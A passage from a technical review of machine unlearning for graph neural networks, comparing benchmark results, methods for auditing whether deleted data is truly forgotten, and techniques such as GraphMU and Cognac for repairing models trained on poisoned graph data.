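As with GraphEraser, the comparison with retraining depends on batch size. On Photo, 5% of the edges is about 6,000 links, so CGU's 316 seconds average about 0.05 seconds per link, compared with 19.7 seconds for retraining. D'Angelo and colleagues note that the developers of certified methods often tested them on only tens of edges.

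The certificate also lowers accuracy, because it requires the linear model. Before any deletion, SGC's accuracy was 3.5 points lower than the GCN's on Photo, 11.5 lower on DBLP and 22.5 lower on ogbn-arxiv. After the deletions, CGU's accuracy on Flickr was 5.3%, compared with 44.9% for the retrained SGC. Jain and colleagues found a similar failure with ScaleGUN after node deletions. On Roman-Empire, its accuracy was 15.3%, compared with 42.6% for retraining, and the two models agreed on only 5.6% of the test nodes. CGU did better in that test, with a fidelity of at least 96% on all six graphs.

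### Where the benchmarks disagree

The benchmarks rank the same methods differently. On Citeseer, Fan and colleagues report 63.6% for MEGU and 62.6% for GIF, well below Projector's 77.0%. Jain and colleagues report 77% for MEGU and 76% for GIF, about the same as Projector. Fan and colleagues used SGC and Jain and colleagues used a GCN, which may explain the difference. If so, results for one type of GNN are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on another.

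In Fan and colleagues' tests, methods that train the model further classified nodes best, particularly SGU and D2DGN, which Jain and colleagues didn't test. At predicting links after edge deletions, GIF and IDEA did best on most graphs, and MEGU often did little better than guessing. The shard-based methods were also weak on this task. GraphEraser's AUC was 67 on Cora, compared with 85 for GIF, and GUIDE's was 50 on Physics, which is chance level. When Jain and colleagues deleted edges and tested node classification instead, GraphEraser matched retraining on all five graphs. Splitting the graph removes many of the links that a link predictor learns from, but a node classifier can also use the node features. Fan and colleagues conclude that shard-based and influence-function methods apply to more tasks, and that methods with further training do best on the tasks they were designed for. The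 link-prediction results suggest, however, that social networks should avoid sharding for friend recommendations.

Results for GNNDelete also conflict. Fan and colleagues measured a link-prediction score of 90.6 on DBLP, close to the best method's score, while D'Angelo and colleagues measured between 59 and 73 on the same graph, depending on which edges they deleted. The two groups used different types of GNN and different forget sets.

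The running times conflict as well. Jain and colleagues measured 5.31 seconds for IDEA on ogbn-arxiv, about half as long as retraining. D'Angelo and colleagues measured 42.0 seconds, compared with 45.6 for retraining. GNNDelete ran out of memory for Jain and colleagues but took 20.9 seconds for D'Angelo and colleagues, whose GPU had twice the memory. In their tests on a GCN, most methods were faster than retraining, and training the old model further on the remaining edges took 9.5 seconds.

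The groups also disagree about memory, even though two of them share code. Fan and colleagues found that GUIDE consistently used little memory, but Jain and colleagues found that it used more than retraining did on every small graph and ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv. Only six methods finished on ogbn-products (2.4 million nodes), the largest graph that Fan and colleagues timed.

Two of the eight conclusions in the preprint by Fan and colleagues (the NeurIPS version has ten) concern efficiency. Shard-based methods need more efficient ways to split the graph, influence-function methods need more efficient curvature calculations, and methods that train further need faster preparation. All of them also need to use less time and memory in practice. The three groups agree on this, although some of their measurements differ.

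## Checking that the data is gone and showing it to others

An operator can measure time, memory and accuracy without outside help. Ana, who asked for the deletion, and a regulator handling her complaint need evidence they can check without trusting the operator. The GraphMU paper criticizes weight-editing methods for lacking transparency. Whether that criticism is fair depends on what kind of evidence "transparency" refers to.

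### Four kinds of evidence

Transparency could mean a record of which data trained which model, or a proof that the unlearned model differs from a retrained one by no more than a set amount. It could also mean a test in which someone attacks the model and fails to find the deleted data, or an explanation that people without mathematical training can follow.

| Evidence | Shard-based methods | Weight-editing methods | Closed-form linear models |
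|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The new shard model never used the deleted record | The model used the record, then the operator edited the weights | Anyone with the remaining data can recompute the weights |
| Proof | Exact for a fixed split | A bound for some methods, mostly on linear models | Exact |
| Test by attack | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Readable explanation | A list of shards and their members | Scores from an explanation tool | Two sums with terms subtracted |

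If the operator trained the model in shards, an auditor can retrain Ana's shard alone and compare the result with the operator's new model for that shard. This doesn't check the split or the weights that combine the shard models, and both may still reflect Ana's data. If the operator edited the model's weights instead, the auditor can rerun the edit, often in under a second, but this confirms only that the operator applied the formula. The auditor has to retrain the whole model to find out whether the formula removed the influence of Ana's data.

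The objection therefore applies to GNNDelete, MEGU, GIF and ETR, which offer neither a clean record nor a proved bound, and equally to GraphMU, which fine-tunes the old weights. It does not apply to CGU, CEU and ScaleGUN on linear models, which have a bound that GraphMU lacks, or to GraphEditor, which edits weights and arrives at exactly the retrained ones. Attacks need only a model's outputs, so they give neither family an advantage.

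### Why the weights alone prove nothing

Xue and colleagues divide checks into behavioural ones, which use a model's outputs, and parametric ones, which use its weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can prove a deletion from the weights, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

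Fitting one weight to the numbers 2, 4, 5 and 9 by least squares gives their mean, 5. Suppose someone asks for the 5 to be deleted. The mean of the other three numbers is also 5, so an operator who retrained would have the same model as one who ignored the request.

A complete training log doesn't prove that a data point was left out of training. Training usually proceeds in small batches, and each step uses only the batch's average gradient. With the numbers 2, 4, 7 and 9, the batches {2, 9} and {4, 7} both have a mean of 5.5, so they move the weight by the same amount. An operator who trained on the 9 could write {4, 7} in the log, and an auditor who repeated the logged steps would get the same weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. An operator can at most show that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside inspection.

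This matches the definition of exact unlearning, which compares the distributions of two procedures. An auditor who receives one file of weights has a single draw from such a distribution. One possible remedy is for the operator to fix the batch order, random seeds and settings before training and deposit a fingerprint of them with a third party, so that the operator can't choose batches afterwards to fit the weights.

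Certificates based on noise need the same precaution. In CGU, the operator adds a random term $b^\top\theta$ to the training error. An operator who kept the old weights could add Ana's gradient to $b$ and claim that the sum was the original noise. Retraining without Ana, using the claimed noise, would then give exactly the old weights. If the noise is large compared with one person's gradient, nobody could detect the substitution from the numbers, so the operator has to commit to $b$ in advance.

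Selective reporting is a simpler way to mislead. Xue and colleagues warn that a provider may show only the checks that its model passed, and that a model can pass one check while failing another.

### A verifier based on explanations

Ahsan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Forget and Explain*, try to produce evidence that a regulator or an affected user could read. Their software compares snapshots of the model taken before and after the deletion. Each snapshot contains a heatmap, which gives every node $v$ a score $a_v$ for how strongly the model's error reacts to small changes in that node's features. It also contains the edges within two steps of the deleted nodes and a small decision tree that imitates the model's predictions.

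They compute five measures. With $F$ for the deleted nodes and $n$ for the number of nodes, the three most important are

$$\text{residual attribution} = \frac{\sum_{v\in F} a_v^{\text{after}}}{\sum_{u} a_u^{\text{after}}}, \qquad \text{heatmap shift} = \frac1n\sum_v \left|a_v^{\text{before}}-a_v^{\text{after}}\right|$$

and the edit distance, which counts the edges that appear in only one of the two neighbourhood graphs. The other two are the heatmap shift averaged over the deleted nodes only and the number of rules that the decision tree loses. Ahsan and colleagues use the rule count only as a rough diagnostic, because the trees vary for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

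They deleted a random 5% of the nodes from five citation and co-author networks, used both a GCN and a GAT, and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows the GCN results on Cora.

| | Residual attribution before | After | Heatmap shift | Edit distance | Membership AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4.77% | 0% | 0.016 | 6,975 | 0.525 |
| GNNDelete | 4.74% | 0% | 0.015 | 6,975 | 0.515 |
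| GraphEditor | 4.70% | 5.32% | 0.006 | 1,113 | 0.521 |
| IDEA | 5.00% | 4.77% | 0.005 | 0 | 0.519 |

Ahsan and colleagues conclude that retraining and GNNDelete forget almost completely, that GraphEditor forgets partially, and that IDEA leaves the model essentially unchanged.

However, these measures mostly describe the graph. The edit distance doesn't involve the model at all, so retraining and GNNDelete have the same value, 6,975. That number is too large to be the effect of the deletion. Cora has 5,278 edges, or 10,556 if each counts in both directions, and deleting a random 5% of the nodes removes about 1,030 of the 10,556. The software probably builds the neighbourhood graph around the deleted nodes, so once they are gone nothing remains of it and every edge counts as removed. GraphEditor's 1,113 is much closer to the real number of lost edges. IDEA's 0 means that the nodes were still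 in the graph when Ahsan and colleagues took the second snapshot.

Residual attribution has the same weakness. It is zero whenever the nodes are absent, as the paper acknowledges. If they are present, one would expect a value near 5%, since they make up 5% of the graph. The heatmap does depend on the weights, but it also changes when nodes are removed.

An operator who removed Ana from the graph but left the weights unchanged would therefore get a residual attribution of 0% and an edit distance as large as retraining would give. Ahsan and colleagues did not test this case, and without it their measures can't show that anyone changed the weights. The measures can show whether an operator still feeds the deleted records into the model, which is worth checking, but a regulator also needs to know whether the weights changed.

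GraphEditor's decision trees, which can have at most eight rules at depth three, lost all eight on Citeseer, Pubmed and Physics. This would also happen if the model put nearly every node in the same class. Ahsan and colleagues don't report accuracy, so a model that has stopped working could be mistaken for one that has forgotten the data. Cong and Mahdavi proved GraphEditor exact for linear models only, and the test used a GCN and a GAT.

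### Membership tests find almost nothing

Ahsan and colleagues ran membership tests, which look for traces of the deleted records in the model's outputs. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.56 for every method, both before and after deletion. On Cora it was 0.520 before deletion, so there was almost no trace to detect.

D'Angelo and colleagues used a version for edges, trying to separate nodes near the deleted edges from test nodes by the size of the model's error. On a GCN, nearly all scores fell between 0.48 and 0.53. On DBLP, IDEA reached 0.599 and GNNDelete 0.633, and they attribute GNNDelete's score to damage to the model. With SGC on the same graph, the unedited model scored 0.604 and the retrained one 0.601. A score of 0.6 there reflects the graph and the type of model, so deletion can't be expected to lower it.

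Jain and colleagues measured how much each node's predicted probabilities changed between the original and the unlearned model, and tested whether they changed more for deleted nodes than for test nodes. Most methods scored close to 0.5, while Projector, GraphEraser and GNNDelete deviated noticeably from it. An operator who did nothing would also pass, because no prediction would change and the score would be exactly 0.5. A retrained model might fail, since removing a record from the training data tends to change the prediction for that record most.

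Gaur and Sharma's results show that an auditor who relies on a membership test could also reject an exact deletion. In 108 of their 109 exact deletions, the membership score was between 0.495 and 0.502. The remaining one, which deleted the features of 50 nodes in WikiCS, scored 1.000, although its weights also matched the retrained ones. They blame the small forget set, but chance alone would hardly produce a perfect score on 50 records, so a fault in the test seems more likely.

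### GNNDelete and IDEA change places

Jain and colleagues also ran an inversion test, which measures how well someone can recover deleted edges from the unlearned model's outputs. The test uses signals such as disturbances in the model's confidence near a deletion.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Photo | Amazon-Ratings | Roman-Empire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNDelete | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
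| Projector | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| GraphEraser | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GIF | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| IDEA | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

GNNDelete, which Ahsan and colleagues rated as nearly complete, is by far the worst method here, and IDEA, which they rated as ineffective, is among the best. GNNDelete also came last in a further test of whether the model still confidently predicts the old class of deleted nodes, scoring from 0.52 to 0.81 while every other method stayed near 0.5.

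GNNDelete's result is consistent with its forgetting loss, which makes the two ends of a deleted edge unusual compared with their surroundings. This can add evidence, absent from the original model, that someone asked for a deletion there.

IDEA's inversion score of 0.52 is less convincing as a success because Jain and colleagues give no scores for the unedited or retrained model. Without them, it is unclear whether the score comes from forgetting or from an attack that fails against any model. The link tests by D'Angelo and colleagues, described below, suggest that IDEA sometimes changes the outputs very little.

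Projector's results also lack a retrained model for comparison. Jain and colleagues count its scores of up to 0.60 as a failure to forget. But Projector runs on its own linear GNN, and Gaur and Sharma measured 0.64 on Cora for a linear model after exact deletion, using a similar inversion test. Projector may therefore leak no more than a retrained version of it would.

Inversion scores also vary greatly between studies. Jain and colleagues measured 0.53 for GIF on Cora, while the paper that introduced the inversion attack reports 0.83. Jain and colleagues mainly deleted nodes and the other paper's results are for deleted edges. The two studies may also have used different models and settings. A score from one study therefore can't be used as the pass mark in another.

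### Retrained models also reveal links

D'Angelo and colleagues ran two further tests on the graph without the deleted edges. Both measure how well a tester can tell deleted edges from pairs of nodes that were never connected. The link stealing test uses the similarity of the two nodes' predicted class probabilities. LinkTeller, developed by other researchers, measures how much one node's output changes when the tester slightly alters the other node's features.

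The table gives the link stealing scores after deleting the 5% of edges with the highest WalkCentrality, which are in well-connected parts of the graph.

| | Photo | Computers | DBLP | Flickr | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GCN** | | | | | |
| Unedited model | 0.639 | 0.525 | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.833 |
| Retrained model | 0.635 | 0.587 | 0.729 | 0.765 | 0.833 |
| IDEA | 0.641 | 0.525 | 0.705 | 0.746 | 0.833 |
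| GNNDelete | 0.530 | 0.826 | 0.865 | 0.625 | 0.682 |
| **SGC** | | | | | |
| Unedited model | 0.538 | 0.542 | 0.600 | 0.902 | 0.533 |
| Retrained model | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.552 | 0.906 | 0.534 |
| CGU | 0.621 | 0.512 | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.505 |
| ScaleGUN | 0.604 | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.638 | 0.506 |
| CEU | 0.538 | 0.542 | 0.600 | 0.902 | 0.533 |

On ogbn-arxiv, a tester still scores 0.833 on a GCN trained without the deleted citations, which the model can't have memorized. Papers that cite each other tend to share a subject, so the model gives them similar predictions whether or not it was trained on the citation. Ana and Ben would probably still look like friends after their friendship was deleted, because they have similar hobbies and perhaps other friends in common.

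D'Angelo and colleagues treat 0.5 as the ideal score, whatever the retrained model scores. This mixes up whether the model has forgotten the link, which depends on the comparison with the retrained model, and whether outsiders can still guess the link, which depends on the score itself. Ana may care more about the second question, but no unlearning method that imitates retraining can bring the score down to 0.5 when retraining leaves it at 0.833.

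The table shows little about forgetting for most GCN methods, because the unedited and retrained models already score almost the same. IDEA matches the unedited model to three decimals on three of the five graphs. GNNDelete scores far above the retrained model on two graphs and far below it on three. Its accuracy on Photo had collapsed, so the model hides the links there mainly because it no longer works.

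A score far below 0.5 can also indicate a leak, because a tester could reverse every guess. With SGC on Flickr, LinkTeller scored 0.082 for the unedited model and 0.059 for the retrained one. Reversing the guesses would raise these scores to 0.92 and 0.94. D'Angelo and colleagues correct for this in the link stealing test but not in LinkTeller.

### Links in sparse parts of the graph

When D'Angelo and colleagues instead deleted the 5% of edges with the lowest WalkCentrality, LinkTeller scored about 0.75 to 0.85 for every method on all five graphs except Flickr. They attribute the high scores to the larger local effect of deleting an edge in a sparse region. Accuracy hardly differed between the two sets of deletions.

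They describe this as a weakness of existing unlearning methods, but retraining has it too. In one of their tests on DBLP, LinkTeller scored 0.749 on the retrained model, 0.748 on the unedited one, and between 0.74 and 0.78 on most methods. The high score must therefore come largely from the remaining graph. In a two-layer GCN, a change in one node's features cannot reach another node more than two steps away, so most random pairs in a large sparse graph have no influence on each other. But two people who ended a friendship often still share a friend, and their nodes can still influence each other through that friend.

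Real requests probably fall between the extremes. When D'Angelo and colleagues deleted links within one research community on DBLP, the retrained model scored 0.677.

Test results also depend on how much of the graph the tester has. In a link stealing test on Photo, the unedited model scored 0.641 when the tester had a quarter of the remaining graph and 0.518 when the tester had none of it. The unlearning methods differed by more, from 0.626 to 0.861 for a tester with a quarter of the graph, but mostly because some of them made links easier to guess. The best method scored only 0.015 below the unedited model. In that test, keeping the graph private therefore hid links better than any of the unlearning methods did.

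### What a certificate does to leakage

Certified methods didn't consistently lower leakage. CGU and ScaleGUN raised the link stealing score on Photo by 8.3 and 6.6 points and lowered it on Flickr by about 25 points, compared with the unedited SGC. On ogbn-arxiv, all three certified methods raised the LinkTeller score. D'Angelo and colleagues explain that a certificate bounds the distance between weights, which isn't what the attacks measure.

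A certificate of the usual kind covers everything that anyone can compute from the weights, including the result of an attack. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, a guess that succeeds 20% of the time against the retrained model can succeed at most $0.2e + 0.0001$, or about 54%, of the time against the unlearned one, and must succeed at least 7% of the time. The certificate therefore keeps leakage only within wide limits of the retrained model's leakage. If the retrained model reveals links, the certified one may reveal them too.

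The retrained SGC was also the wrong reference for CGU and ScaleGUN, whose certificates assume retraining with the same noise and procedure. On Photo, CGU's model was 92.4% accurate and the retrained SGC 85.7%, so the two probably came from different procedures. CEU's link stealing scores equal the unedited model's to three decimals on all five graphs, which suggests that its edit barely changed the predictions.

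### A leakage floor for exact deletion

Gaur and Sharma tested how much of the leakage remains when the deletion is perfect. Their ridge models can be recomputed exactly, so their scores are the same as a retrained model's. They ran two versions of the inversion attack, one based on membership inference and the other on link stealing, and compared the results with the published scores of GIF, CEU and gradient ascent.

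| | Membership version, exact deletion | Membership version, approximate methods | Link stealing version, exact deletion | Link stealing version, approximate methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.643 | 0.826–0.834 | 0.871 | 0.833–0.854 |
| Citeseer | 0.686 | 0.799–0.817 | 0.901 | 0.842–0.862 |
| Pubmed | 0.922 | 0.905–0.908 | 0.956 | 0.953–0.957 |

Gaur and Sharma conclude that approximate methods leak 0.11 to 0.18 more than necessary on Cora and Citeseer. Their finding that an exact deletion can still leak this much is solid, and it agrees with the results for retrained models in D'Angelo and colleagues' tests. The size of the excess is not reliable, because they measured the exact deletion on their own linear model and copied the other scores from a paper that used different models. In four of the six comparisons, at least one approximate method leaks less than the exact deletion,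 which could not happen if the exact score were a lower limit for those models. Retraining a GCN would give a valid lower limit for GIF on that GCN.

### Easy and hard deletions

A test can also fail to find a trace because the model barely memorised the deleted records. In their main comparison, Ding and colleagues deleted 5% of the nodes at random, or the 5% that the model had memorised least (easy) or most (hard), and scored each method by

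$$(1-d_{\text{deleted}})\,(1-d_{\text{remaining}})\,(1-d_{\text{test}})$$

where each $d$ is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on that group of nodes. A perfect match scores 100%. Ding and colleagues include Unlink to Unlearn, which doesn't change the weights at all, so it shows what an operator achieves by only cleaning the graph. The table gives the scores for a GCN on Cora.

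| | Easy nodes | Random nodes | Hard nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlink to Unlearn | 97.9 | 92.7 | 43.2 |
| GNNDelete | 97.7 | 88.6 | 43.1 |
| MEGU | 97.7 | 91.0 | 43.0 |
| ETR | 98.7 | 92.7 | 44.8 |
| GIF | 98.8 | 94.3 | 47.7 |
| IDEA | 88.4 | 88.7 | 65.8 |
| MGU | 98.9 | 97.8 | 97.2 |

Leaving the weights unchanged is almost perfect on easy nodes. On hard nodes, GNNDelete and MEGU do no better than leaving the weights unchanged, and with random deletions, they and IDEA do slightly worse. A method may therefore pass a test on random nodes without having changed anything that mattered.

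IDEA's score of 65.8 on hard nodes may come from its random noise, which would disturb memorised predictions and also explain its lower score on easy nodes. IDEA lost this advantage with a GAT, scoring 47.4 on hard nodes against 49.7 for Unlink to Unlearn. The gap between easy and hard nodes was smaller on ogbn-arxiv, where Unlink to Unlearn with a GCN fell only from 96.4 on easy nodes to 87.7 on hard ones. MGU, Ding and colleagues' own method, trains the model further with an objective that adapts to how strongly the model relied on each record.

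On Citeseer, the reported centrality values mean that an easy-to-unlearn node has about eight neighbours and a hard-to-unlearn node has about one. Someone with a single friend on a social network is therefore harder to remove from the weights and, according to D'Angelo and colleagues' results, easier to link to that friend afterwards.

### A procedure for checking

These tests mean little unless their results are compared with the scores of a retrained model and the old model on the same data. An operator can produce both sets of scores in a trial before real requests arrive.

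1. Before training, record the code, settings, random seeds, batch order and any noise, and deposit a fingerprint of the record with the auditor.
2. Let the auditor choose a trial forget set of the same kind and size as the expected requests. It should include nodes with only one or two neighbours and, if possible, some with wrong labels.
3. Retrain several times without the forget set, from different random starts, and apply the unlearning method to the original model.
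4. Remove the forget set from the graph, and run the original, unlearned and retrained models on what remains. This separates a change in the weights from a change in the graph.
5. Run the same tests on all the models. They should include predictions for the deleted records, since those revealed the most in Ding and colleagues' experiments, and a link test if the request covers edges. An AUC below 0.5 counts as 1 minus that AUC.
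6. Discard any test on which the original model lies within the spread of the retrained ones, because it can't detect forgetting. For the others, calculate how far the method has moved:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{unlearned}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{retrained}}}$$

Here $s$ is a model's score on the test, averaged over runs in the case of the retrained model. Suppose the original model predicts the old labels of 90% of the hard nodes, the retrained models predict 50% on average, and the unlearned model predicts 85%. Progress is 5/40, or 12.5%, so the method has failed, even if its accuracy on other nodes is perfect. A value well above 1 is also a failure, because a model that is unusually wrong about certain records reveals that they were deleted.

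7. Report the retrained model's own leakage separately. If outsiders can guess deleted links from it, the operator has to restrict access to the outputs or the graph, or add noise during training, since a better unlearning method won't help.
8. Give the auditor every result, including the failed tests, together with the record from step 1.

The auditor can also pick a few real requests and retrain the affected shards in a shard-based system, or recompute the weights after every request in a closed-form model. For a weight-editing method without a certificate, the trial is the main evidence, and it applies to real requests only as far as they resemble those in the trial. If a request concerns people who are much more connected or unusual than those in the trial, the operator should repeat the trial with records similar to theirs or retrain.

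## Repairing a model trained on poisoned data

Ana's deletion request names the records to remove, and the operator can assume that everyone else's data are correct. But an operator who discovers that someone has manipulated the training data has to find the manipulated records first, and usually finds only some of them, so the remaining data may contain more.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) call repairing a model trained on poisoned data corrective unlearning. They use $\alpha$ for the share of manipulated records that the operator has identified. They measure accuracy against the correct labels, separately for the affected data, such as two classes whose labels an attacker swapped, and for everything else. A good method restores accuracy on the affected data at a small $\alpha$ without lowering it elsewhere.

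A privacy deletion usually lowers accuracy somewhat, whereas a repair should raise it on the affected data. In a repair, the operator also has nothing to keep secret and may retain the manipulated records to look for similar ones.

### Why retraining is no longer the standard

Goel and colleagues put a small white mark on 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of photos in ten classes, and relabelled all 500 as one class. A model trained on these data tends to put any image with the mark in that class. Retraining without the marked images they had identified didn't help when they had identified fewer than 80% of them. In another test they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, and the results of retraining improved steadily as they identified more of the swapped images.

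The difference probably comes from the share of wrong labels left after deletion. Every marked image has the wrong label, so if 100 of the 500 remain, the model still sees the mark only with the wrong class. Among 100 cats, 50 have the wrong label, and deleting 40 of those leaves 10 wrong labels among 60 cats, or 17%, so most of the labels are now correct. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) gives 80% as the share below which existing methods degrade rapidly, but the cat and dog case suggests that the threshold depends on the manipulation.

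In experiments, researchers can still build a proper standard for comparison because they manipulated the data themselves. They either retrain without any of the manipulated records or train on data with the manipulations undone. A real operator can do neither without knowing every manipulated record.

Selective Synaptic Dampening shrinks the weights that matter much more to the identified records than to the rest. In these tests, it restored accuracy on marked images when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of them. But it lowered accuracy on the other CIFAR-10 images by 8.9 points and did not correct the confusion between cats and dogs. The mark's effect seems to depend on a few weights, some of them up to 800 times as important to the marked images as to the rest, while the confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many. ETR's erase stage shrinks weights by a similar ratio,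 so it may have the same strength and weakness.

### How GraphMU finds manipulated records

GraphMU handles injected nodes, altered features and added edges. Wu, Cao and colleagues consider an operator who knows which records were manipulated and can therefore skip detection, one who knows only how many were, and one who knows neither.

For injected nodes, GraphMU uses an existing detector called BWGNN, which passes the node features through several filters. Apart from a scaling constant, each filter multiplies the features by

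$$L^{p}\,(2I-L)^{q}$$

$L$ is the normalised Laplacian, a matrix that subtracts a weighted sum of the neighbours' values from each node's own value, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves values unchanged. A filter with a large $p$ keeps the differences between neighbours, and one with a large $q$ keeps what they have in common. Fake accounts tend to differ from the people they attach to, so they stand out in the filters with large $p$. A small neural network turns the filtered values into a probability that the node is fake. The network must learn from examples of fake nodes, but Wu, Cao and colleagues do not explain where an operator who knows nothing about the attack would get them.

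To find nodes with altered features, GraphMU compares each node with its neighbours by Jaccard similarity, the number of features they share divided by the number that either has. If one node is a paper containing the words "graph", "node", "edge" and "kernel" and another is a paper containing "graph", "node" and "proof", they share two words out of five and score 0.4. GraphMU flags a node if its similarity to, for example, more than half of its neighbours is below a threshold.

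For added edges, it uses SimRank, which rates two nodes as similar if their neighbours are similar:

$$s(v,u) = \frac{1}{2\,|N(v)|\,|N(u)|}\sum_{x\in N(v)}\;\sum_{y\in N(u)} s(x,y), \qquad s(v,v)=1$$

$N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours. GraphMU flags edges whose two ends have a low SimRank score. In the chain of four friends, that would flag every real friendship. Ana and Cleo score 1/3 because they share a friend, but Ana and Ben score 0, as do the other two pairs of friends. Two nodes have a positive score only if walks of equal length from both can meet, and for direct neighbours this requires a loop with an odd number of edges, such as a triangle. Real networks have many triangles, but using SimRank would probably still flag real edges in their sparse parts.

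Wu, Cao and colleagues tell operators who know how many edges were added to pick the flagged edges with the highest similarity first. Those edges are the least suspicious, so this is probably a slip. The researchers also write that they used BWGNN to find the manipulated records in their experiments, so the results may not test the other two detectors.

### Cutting out a clean subgraph and fine-tuning on it

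GraphMU next builds a small training graph around the flagged records. For an injected node, it takes all nodes within two steps except the injected node itself. For a node with altered features, it keeps the node and replaces its features with the average of its neighbours' features. For an added edge, it takes everything within two steps of either end except the edge itself. The union of these pieces is the clean subgraph.

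If Ana is a fake account, the subgraph contains Ben, Cleo and their friendship. Dan is three steps from Ana, so the subgraph excludes him and his label, which is one of only two.

The operator then trains the poisoned model further on this subgraph, using the ordinary classification loss with no weights frozen. The loss has no term that pushes the model away from the manipulated records, so GraphMU relies on the new training to overwrite what the model learned from them. If the detector missed any manipulated nodes in the subgraph, the model would train on those too.

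Wu, Cao and colleagues tested GraphMU only on a GCN, against four published attacks. It repaired the model to some degree in every case. It did worst when given the number of manipulated records, and better when given no information. Without that number as a limit, the detector can flag more nodes, which enlarges the subgraph used for fine-tuning, and the extra data may explain part of the improvement.

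The number of training rounds mattered more than the size of the subgraph, and five rounds worked best. On Cora and Citeseer, performance declined with 10, 20 and 50 rounds and eventually fell below that of the poisoned model. Wu, Cao and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting. An operator without correctly labelled test data might not notice it.

The table gives their times in seconds when GraphMU knows all the manipulated records.

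| | Retraining | Altered features | Injected nodes | Added edges | Features and edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 6.33 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 2.46 | 2.66 |
| Cora-ML | 7.26 | 1.27 | 0.37 | 3.27 | 3.12 |
| Citeseer | 7.52 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 2.61 | 2.41 |
| Pubmed | 19.21 | 55.60 | 11.76 | 11.74 | 4.18 |

On Pubmed, GraphMU took almost three times as long to repair altered features as retraining took, and it needed 83.02 seconds when it had no information about the attack. Wu, Cao and colleagues attribute this to the search through the whole graph and the larger number of manipulated nodes. The reported times may leave out most of the detection work, because GraphMU was often slightly faster when it had to find the manipulated records than when it knew them. The comparison also depends on how long retraining takes, and Jain and colleagues retrained a GCN on Cora in 0.65 seconds.

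### GraphMU's validation rule

Wu, Cao and colleagues check the repair by looking at the neighbours of a manipulated node. If a neighbour belongs to the same class as the manipulated node, the model's probability for that class should fall. If the neighbour belongs to a different class, either the probability of its own class should not fall or the probability of the manipulated node's class should fall.

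This rule can reject a good repair. Suppose a fake account and a real neighbour are both in the class of people who would join the cycling club, and the poisoned model gives the neighbour a probability of 0.6. The repair fails the check if it correctly raises that probability to 0.8, but passes if it lowers it to 0.59. The rule sets no minimum size for a change, so random changes to the weights would often pass too. As evidence, Wu, Cao and colleagues show how the predictions changed around one example per attack on Cora. The accuracy figures are better evidence that GraphMU repaired the model.

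### Cognac

In *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues apply corrective unlearning to graphs. They manipulate the data by swapping labels between nodes of two classes or adding edges between them. The share of manipulated training nodes ranges from 1.45% on the largest version of Cora to 39% on Pubmed. Their method, Cognac, starts from the poisoned model and the subset of manipulated records that the operator has identified. If those records are edges, Cognac treats the nodes at both ends as manipulated.

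Cognac first looks for the neighbours that the bad nodes influenced most. Like MEGU, it inverts the bad nodes' features, but it then runs the trained model on both the original and inverted features and selects the nearby nodes whose outputs change most, for example the top 4%. When Kolipaka and colleagues replaced Cognac's selection method with MEGU's, accuracy on the affected classes of Cora fell from 75.5% to 48.7%, and selection took eight times as long.

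Cognac then moves the selected neighbours' representations away from the bad nodes and towards their other neighbours. For a selected node $v$, another neighbour $p$ and a bad node $n$, the loss is

$$L_{v,p,n} = -\log\sigma(z_v^\top z_p)-\log\sigma(-z_v^\top z_n)$$

where $z$ is a node's representation and $\sigma$ is here the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $v$ is equally similar to both nodes, with both products equal to 1, the loss is 0.31 + 1.31 = 1.63. Lowering the similarity to the bad node to −1 cuts it to 0.63. Kolipaka and colleagues suggest that this step also corrects manipulated nodes that nobody has identified, because some of them are among the affected neighbours.

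To deal with the wrong labels, Cognac's last step alternates between gradient ascent on the bad nodes' old labels and ordinary training on all the other nodes. Those other nodes still include unidentified manipulated ones, so too much ordinary training would teach the model the attack again. Cognac therefore uses separate optimisers and learning rates for ascent and ordinary training, usually with a lower rate for ascent. It repeats the contrastive step and the label step in turn.

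The table shows how each part contributes, with accuracy in percent.

| | CS, affected classes | CS, other classes | Cora, affected classes | Cora, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 44.3 | 89.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| Contrastive step only | 47.2 | 89.8 | 42.1 | 60.5 |
| Ascent and ordinary training only | 67.2 | 86.6 | 59.9 | 61.3 |
| Cognac | 79.3 | 82.3 | 75.5 | 56.6 |
| Model trained on correct data | 90.1 | 90.0 | 71.1 | 60.7 |

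On CS, Cognac gained 35 points on the two affected classes and lost 7.5 on the other thirteen, so overall accuracy would rise only if the affected classes contain more than about 18% of the test nodes. The average loss on unaffected classes across different shares of identified records was smaller, at 0.4 points for swapped labels on CS and 1.4 for added edges. On Cora, Cognac did better on the affected classes than the model trained on correct data, and worse on the others. This may be partly because it learned to predict the two affected classes more often.

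Cognac recovered most of the lost accuracy with only 5% of the manipulated records identified, and it usually beat retraining without the identified records. On ogbn-arxiv, it beat retraining by more than 10%. Kolipaka and colleagues describe Cognac as eight times more efficient than retraining, but Jain and colleagues found that it took two to three times as long.

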